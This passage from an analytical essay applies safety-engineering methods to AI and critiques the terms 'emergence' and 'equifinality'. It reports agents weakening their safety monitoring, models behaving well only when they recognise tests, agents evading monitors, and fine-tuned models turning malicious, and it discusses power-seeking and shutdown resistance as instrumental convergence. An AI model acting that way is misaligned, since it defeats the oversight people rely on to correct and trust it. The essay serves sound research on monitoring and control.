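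Some published figures show which delay matters more. Carlucci and colleagues cite about 30 minutes between the end of a coding agent's session and human review, a figure from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping models, output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Suppose that the safety team decides the moment it sees the case. The share of the delay that comes before the decision is then:

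1,800 s / (1,800 s + 35 s) ≈ 98%

An instant off switch would save 35 seconds, while halving the time to review would save 15 minutes. One figure comes from everyday coding and the other from research workloads, so the 98% is an illustration rather than a measurement of a real system.

The delay could be much longer, because the 30 minutes start only when the session ends. After a harmful step in the first hour of a six-hour session, the delay would be more than five hours. The session would be over by then, and the company would need a way to undo the changes. The delay could also be much shorter if an automatic monitor stopped the agent without a person. Either way, analysts can find the problem without knowing anything about how LLMs work inside, and STPA fits AI best in this kind of analysis.

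Feedback can also be wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe developers who think they have trained a model to pursue one goal but have rewarded a slightly different one, and whose tests don't distinguish the two. They also describe a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. More temperature sensors would have helped at Moerdijk, but if a model behaves differently during tests, more tests of the same kind may only add false reassurance.

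### Missing names and moving parts

Analysts also need to know the control structure, and outsiders can see little of an AI company's. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the governance of a generic developer from published safety frameworks, company reports and laws. They examined it with STECA, a related method for checking early plans, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents assign no one to four of the control actions they describe, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents to the regulator. They do name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit.

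Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled these gaps internally. But California law requires one of the unassigned tasks, assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, so outsiders should be able to find out who does it. The researchers didn't estimate how likely their hazards were, because public documents don't contain the data and estimates would have looked more solid than they were. They also expect other analysts would draw a different structure, which fits STPA's modest record on reliability.

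Even a complete diagram goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues used another method, FRAM, to trace how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to danger. In their analysis, exceptions to the rules accumulate, and reviewers get more code than they can read carefully. A new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors are still suited to the old model. Over months, the agent's own code becomes part of the standard people use to judge its later work. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from documents and have not confirmed that they occur.

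The usual response to change is to repeat the analysis, but fast-moving companies may not take the time. LLMs can make the work faster and cheaper. Hong and colleagues had one analyse all their losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to condense them to about 30, but they warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider. If the LLM and the agent were trained similarly, they may also have the same blind spots.

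### When the controlled part acts back

An AI agent, unlike a reactor, can read its safety manual and write to its operators. A capable agent can affect any level above it in the control structure, including the software that monitors it, the employee who supervises it, and the managers and regulators who set the rules, even if it intends no harm. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

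Analysts can represent an agent's influence on its monitor by adding an arrow to the diagram, but they can only add arrows for influences they have thought of. If they overlook one way for a reactor to overheat, the omission does no harm until the conditions that cause it happen to arise. An agent working against its controls would look for whatever the analysts had overlooked, so each omission matters more.

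The published applications barely address this case. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, and that this assumption fails if an agent deliberately evades its monitors. Barrett and colleagues list mismatched goals among the causes of lost control, but they don't try to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. They also leave open whether their framework would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks.

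One argument for trying to model AGI's control structure is that, if AGI turned out to be uncontrollable, the attempt could still help by showing designers that they should not build it. This argument is fair when the control diagram shows a gap in control. But a diagram with no visible gap doesn't show that the system is controllable, because the gap may be in something the analysts left out.

### Guarding a part that nobody understands

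Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers who can't understand an AI component surround it with simpler guards that check its behaviour as it runs. They write that the most critical computer systems typically need less than one failure in a billion demands, and that testing alone can't establish such a rate. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. In conventional systems, engineers get the remaining confidence by understanding the design almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components.

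A guard is another controller, so this approach fits STAMP well. But a guard needs a well-defined requirement to detect trouble. A guard that blocks payments above a limit is easy to build, but nobody knows how to build a simple one that blocks deception. Some guards also need learned components, such as one that must detect pedestrians to keep a self-driving car away from them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of different kinds of guards, with conventional ones as the last resort.

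The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training favours common cases over rare ones. Engineers also can't check before deployment that the training data covers all the important ways new situations may differ. One remedy the National Academies describe is to list the situations a system will meet and set an accuracy target for each. Engineers can do this for a car, where the situations include right turns, fog and motorway junctions. A general-purpose LLM has no such list, because its users keep finding new things to ask for.

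AI developers are aware of the gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk. It accepts that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

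Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss tolerating some failures and learning from them, as a railway might change its signalling after a crash. They think this approach suits new technologies when society can accept some failures. It doesn't directly suit irreversible risks, though similar techniques could help people spot near misses early enough to act.

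## Do emergence and equifinality explain anything about advanced AI?

"Emergent" has at least four meanings in writing about AI. It can describe a property that depends on how parts interact, one that nobody can work out without simulating the system, one that nobody could work out even in principle, or one that nobody expected. Writers often switch between these meanings, so a surprising test score can sound like evidence of one of the stronger kinds of emergence. One way to check for this is to replace the word with a plain description and see whether the claim loses anything.

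Leveson's account of safety would be longer without the word "emergent", but its meaning would be the same. Replacing the word with a plain description also makes it easier to notice when a claim is unfinished. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who described organisations as systems nested inside larger systems. It suggests that general intelligence may be an "emergent property of recursively organised socio-technical systems". In plain words, intelligence may belong to a whole arrangement of models, agents, companies and regulators rather than to any one model. That may be true, but we would still need to know which arrangements have it and how anyone could tell.

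### When the only way to know is to run it

Philosophers have defined emergence more precisely. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's external conditions and the rules for its parts, but only by simulating the system.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. The five-cell "glider" returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one square diagonally. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and Bedau knew of no way to find this out except by running the game.

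This meaning adds something, because it implies that no shortcut exists, even for someone with unlimited computing speed. If it applied to an AI model's behaviour, developers would have a good reason to test the model and watch it in use rather than rely on studying its design. But such claims are hard to establish. Bedau accepted that we usually have no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and relied on experience instead. He also accepted that weak emergence is everywhere and might even include a knife's ability to slice bread. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* narrows the idea by requiring that the large-scale behaviour also have a compressed description.

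A system may follow useful general laws even if predicting its behavior requires a simulation. Nobody can say in advance whether most random starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run thousands of them and measure how often it happens. AI testers do much the same when they measure a failure rate.

Strong emergence is the claim that a whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts, so that nobody could derive its behaviour from them even in principle. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic". He also found little scientific support for it, since its defenders kept citing the same papers from about 25 years earlier. Strong emergence doesn't fit an LLM's behaviour, because a computer calculates each output from the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its input and any random choices. Whether an LLM could be conscious is a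 separate question.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models had and smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

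A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), that it counts as correct only if every token is right, and that errors are independent. If the model's accuracy on each token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its score changes as follows:

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

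0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A modest improvement on each token makes the score more than five times higher. We can work backwards from the addition results in the same way. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
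| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last two models are also much further apart in size than the first two, so the gains here are given per doubling in size. The share of correct sums rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which looks like a sudden takeoff. The implied accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so its growth slowed. The per-digit figures are only an illustration, because they assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true.

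The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole sum. It occurs because every digit has to be right, which suggests that developers could see such a jump coming by measuring accuracy per digit. Calling the ability emergent doesn't explain the jump or suggest a way to predict it.

Scoring may not explain every case, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how widely this explanation applies. But even a real jump can have a gradual cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that small models abruptly learn to produce whole words during training, and argues that gradual changes to the model can cause this.

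### What would count as emergence in a language model?

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term "emergence" for cases where a simpler description of a system becomes possible. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from a few quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking its molecules. To qualify, an LLM would need to form a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to every weight. A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program whose behaviour isn't emergent may still start working only when its last piece is in place.

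They list five conditions, and expect emergence to meet at least some of them:

- The system reorganises as it grows, in a way that allows a simpler description.
- It changes rapidly from one kind of organisation to another, as water does when it freezes.
- It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- It uses abilities gained on one task to solve different ones.

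Test scores alone can't show most of this, so researchers have to look inside the model. An LLM learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so an impressive ability may just reflect what was in the text, whereas the electrical properties of quartz arise from simple atoms without any training. In one promising case, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. But Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that the model used this representation to choose its moves, and another study described the model as a "bag of heuristics".

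They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which means solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. The inverse square law, for example, describes how gravity, electric forces and sound all weaken with distance. In 2025 they saw no proof that LLMs had this kind of intelligence, and compared LLMs to a vast collection of calculators.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that much human expertise would fail the same test. In one experiment he describes, people were asked how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. They had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking from several directions, a strategy that also solves the tumour problem. Only 3 of 15 solved it when nobody told them the story was relevant, but most people did in other versions that included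 a hint. Experts can be just as inflexible. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that a machine with millions of separate, specialised skills could count as generally intelligent.

The argument is partly about what counts as "intelligent", but it becomes useful for safety if we ask about transfer between tasks instead. If a model relies on a few general ideas, good behaviour on some tasks is evidence about how it will behave on others, whereas testers have to check many more skills if the model relies on a lot of separate ones. Experiments can show which description fits a given model better.

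### From bad code to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The examples were computer code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called "emergent misalignment", but "narrow training made the model malicious in general" is more informative.

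The explanation had to come from studies of what changed inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that other kinds of bad training had the same effect. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it responded to a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning. They artificially strengthened each one and found the ten with the most control over misalignment.

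One of the ten corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. It sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' answers did. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model learns about villains from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes it act more like one. Training a model without such stories would be a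 stronger test of where the features come from.

Researchers still disagree about this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two alternatives that don't involve a persona. In one, training that strengthens some features also strengthens others that lie close to them inside the network. In the other, fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and see hostile intent in them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that a leading theory of personas doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona can explain all of the model's behaviour.

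These accounts give developers different things to check, but the word "emergent" fits all of them equally well. Emergent misalignment is also becoming less surprising. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Emergent misalignment may fit Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence better than most emergent abilities do. The standard requires a small set of internal variables, and ten features out of 2.1 million are much closer to that than a jump in a test score is. But researchers had to find those features before anyone could argue this, so the most we can learn from the word "emergent" is that an explanation exists.

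### Equifinality from one equation

Bertalanffy derived equifinality from a simple chemical system. Material flows in at a constant rate a, and a reaction uses up a fixed fraction k of the amount present, Q, in each unit of time:

dQ/dt = a − kQ

The amount stops changing when the two rates are equal, at Q = a/k. If D is the distance from that level, then dD/dt = −kD, so the distance shrinks exponentially. Starting from an amount Q₀, the solution is:

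Q(t) = a/k + (Q₀ − a/k)e^(−kt)

With a = 10 and k = 0.5, the amount approaches 20 whether it starts at 0 or at 100:

| Time | Starting at 0 | Starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

This happens because inflow and use balance at only one level, and the amount moves towards that level from either side. "Equifinality" is a name for this result, which some equations don't produce. If dQ/dt = −(Q − 10)(Q − 20)(Q − 30), a system that starts at 19 ends at 10, while one that starts at 21 ends at 30. We therefore need to know how many stable states a system has before we call it equifinal, and once we know that, the name adds little.

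The derivation was valuable in its time because it answered an argument for vitalism, the view that living things depend on a non-physical force. The biologist Hans Driesch had based that argument on the recovery of divided embryos. Bertalanffy's equation showed that ordinary physical processes can reach the same end from different starts. He also proved that a closed system cannot do this for all its quantities. For example, a sealed vessel that starts with more matter must end with more.

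*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of artificial life, uses the term "equifinality" carefully. It describes simulated creatures that recover their shape after a disturbance but may set off in a new direction. It calls this "partial equifinality" and explains it by identifying which of a creature's properties are free to change and how disturbances affect them.

### Same score, different model

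Hydrologists use "equifinality" for a different problem. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argued that many models and parameter settings can fit the same environmental data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. He noted that modellers often avoid the problem by searching for a single best model and ignoring others that are nearly as good.

Bertalanffy's equation shows why this can be dangerous. A system with a = 10 and k = 0.5 settles at 20, and so does one with a = 2 and k = 0.1. Someone who measured only the final level couldn't tell them apart. If the inflow a then rises by 5 in both, the first settles at 15/0.5 = 30 and the second at 7/0.1 = 70.

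AI researchers call a similar problem underspecification. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that the same training process can produce models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in new conditions. So two models with the same safety score may not be equally safe.

Looking inside a model doesn't always show which explanation of its behaviour is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined neural networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation of their behaviour. Several circuits (parts of a network) could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could match the same network. The persona features may likewise be one of several good descriptions of emergent misalignment, although the steering experiments show that they affect behaviour.

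AI safety writers rarely use the term "equifinality". One exception, the You On AI Field Guide's *Equifinality*, is an online entry rather than a scholarly work. It says that models with different designs reach similar abilities when they have enough data and computing power, and infers that nobody can control such an ability by blocking a single route to it. But similar abilities don't show that training has a single stable end state. Developers train models on similar text for similar purposes, which could explain the similarity, and important differences may remain because of underspecification. The point about control is sensible if several routes exist, but showing this takes evidence about them. If they all depend on the same scarce chips, for example, restricting the chips could still control the ability.

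### Different goals, same steps

Equifinality also resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) traces discussion of this idea, and of the thought experiment about an AI that puts making paperclips above everything else, to at least the early 2000s.

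In Bertalanffy's equation, different starting points lead to the same end, whereas in instrumental convergence the ends differ and only some of the steps are the same. The argument for instrumental convergence is also different, because it depends on what helps a system achieve its goals. A system that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure a disease can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. This leads to dangerous behaviour only if a system plans ahead, has ways to gain power or resist shutdown, and lacks other goals or limits that would stop it. People can dispute each of these conditions, but examples of equifinality in sea urchins and chemical reactions are not evidence for or against them.

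### Words that prompt better questions

Both words can still help people look for hazards. "Emergent" is a reminder to check what happens when parts work together. For example, if one AI agent can read private files and another can send emails, neither can leak the files alone, but they can do it together if they can pass messages to each other. "Equifinality" is a reminder that the same harm may be possible by another route. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a database should also ask whether the agent could overwrite it or lock everyone out by changing the password.

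Engineers can ask "What happens when these work together?" and "How else could this happen?" without using the terms "emergence" and "equifinality". But people under time pressure may stop looking once they have blocked the obvious route, and a familiar term might remind them to continue. Researchers could test this by giving some analysts the terms and others only the plain questions, then comparing the hazards each group finds.
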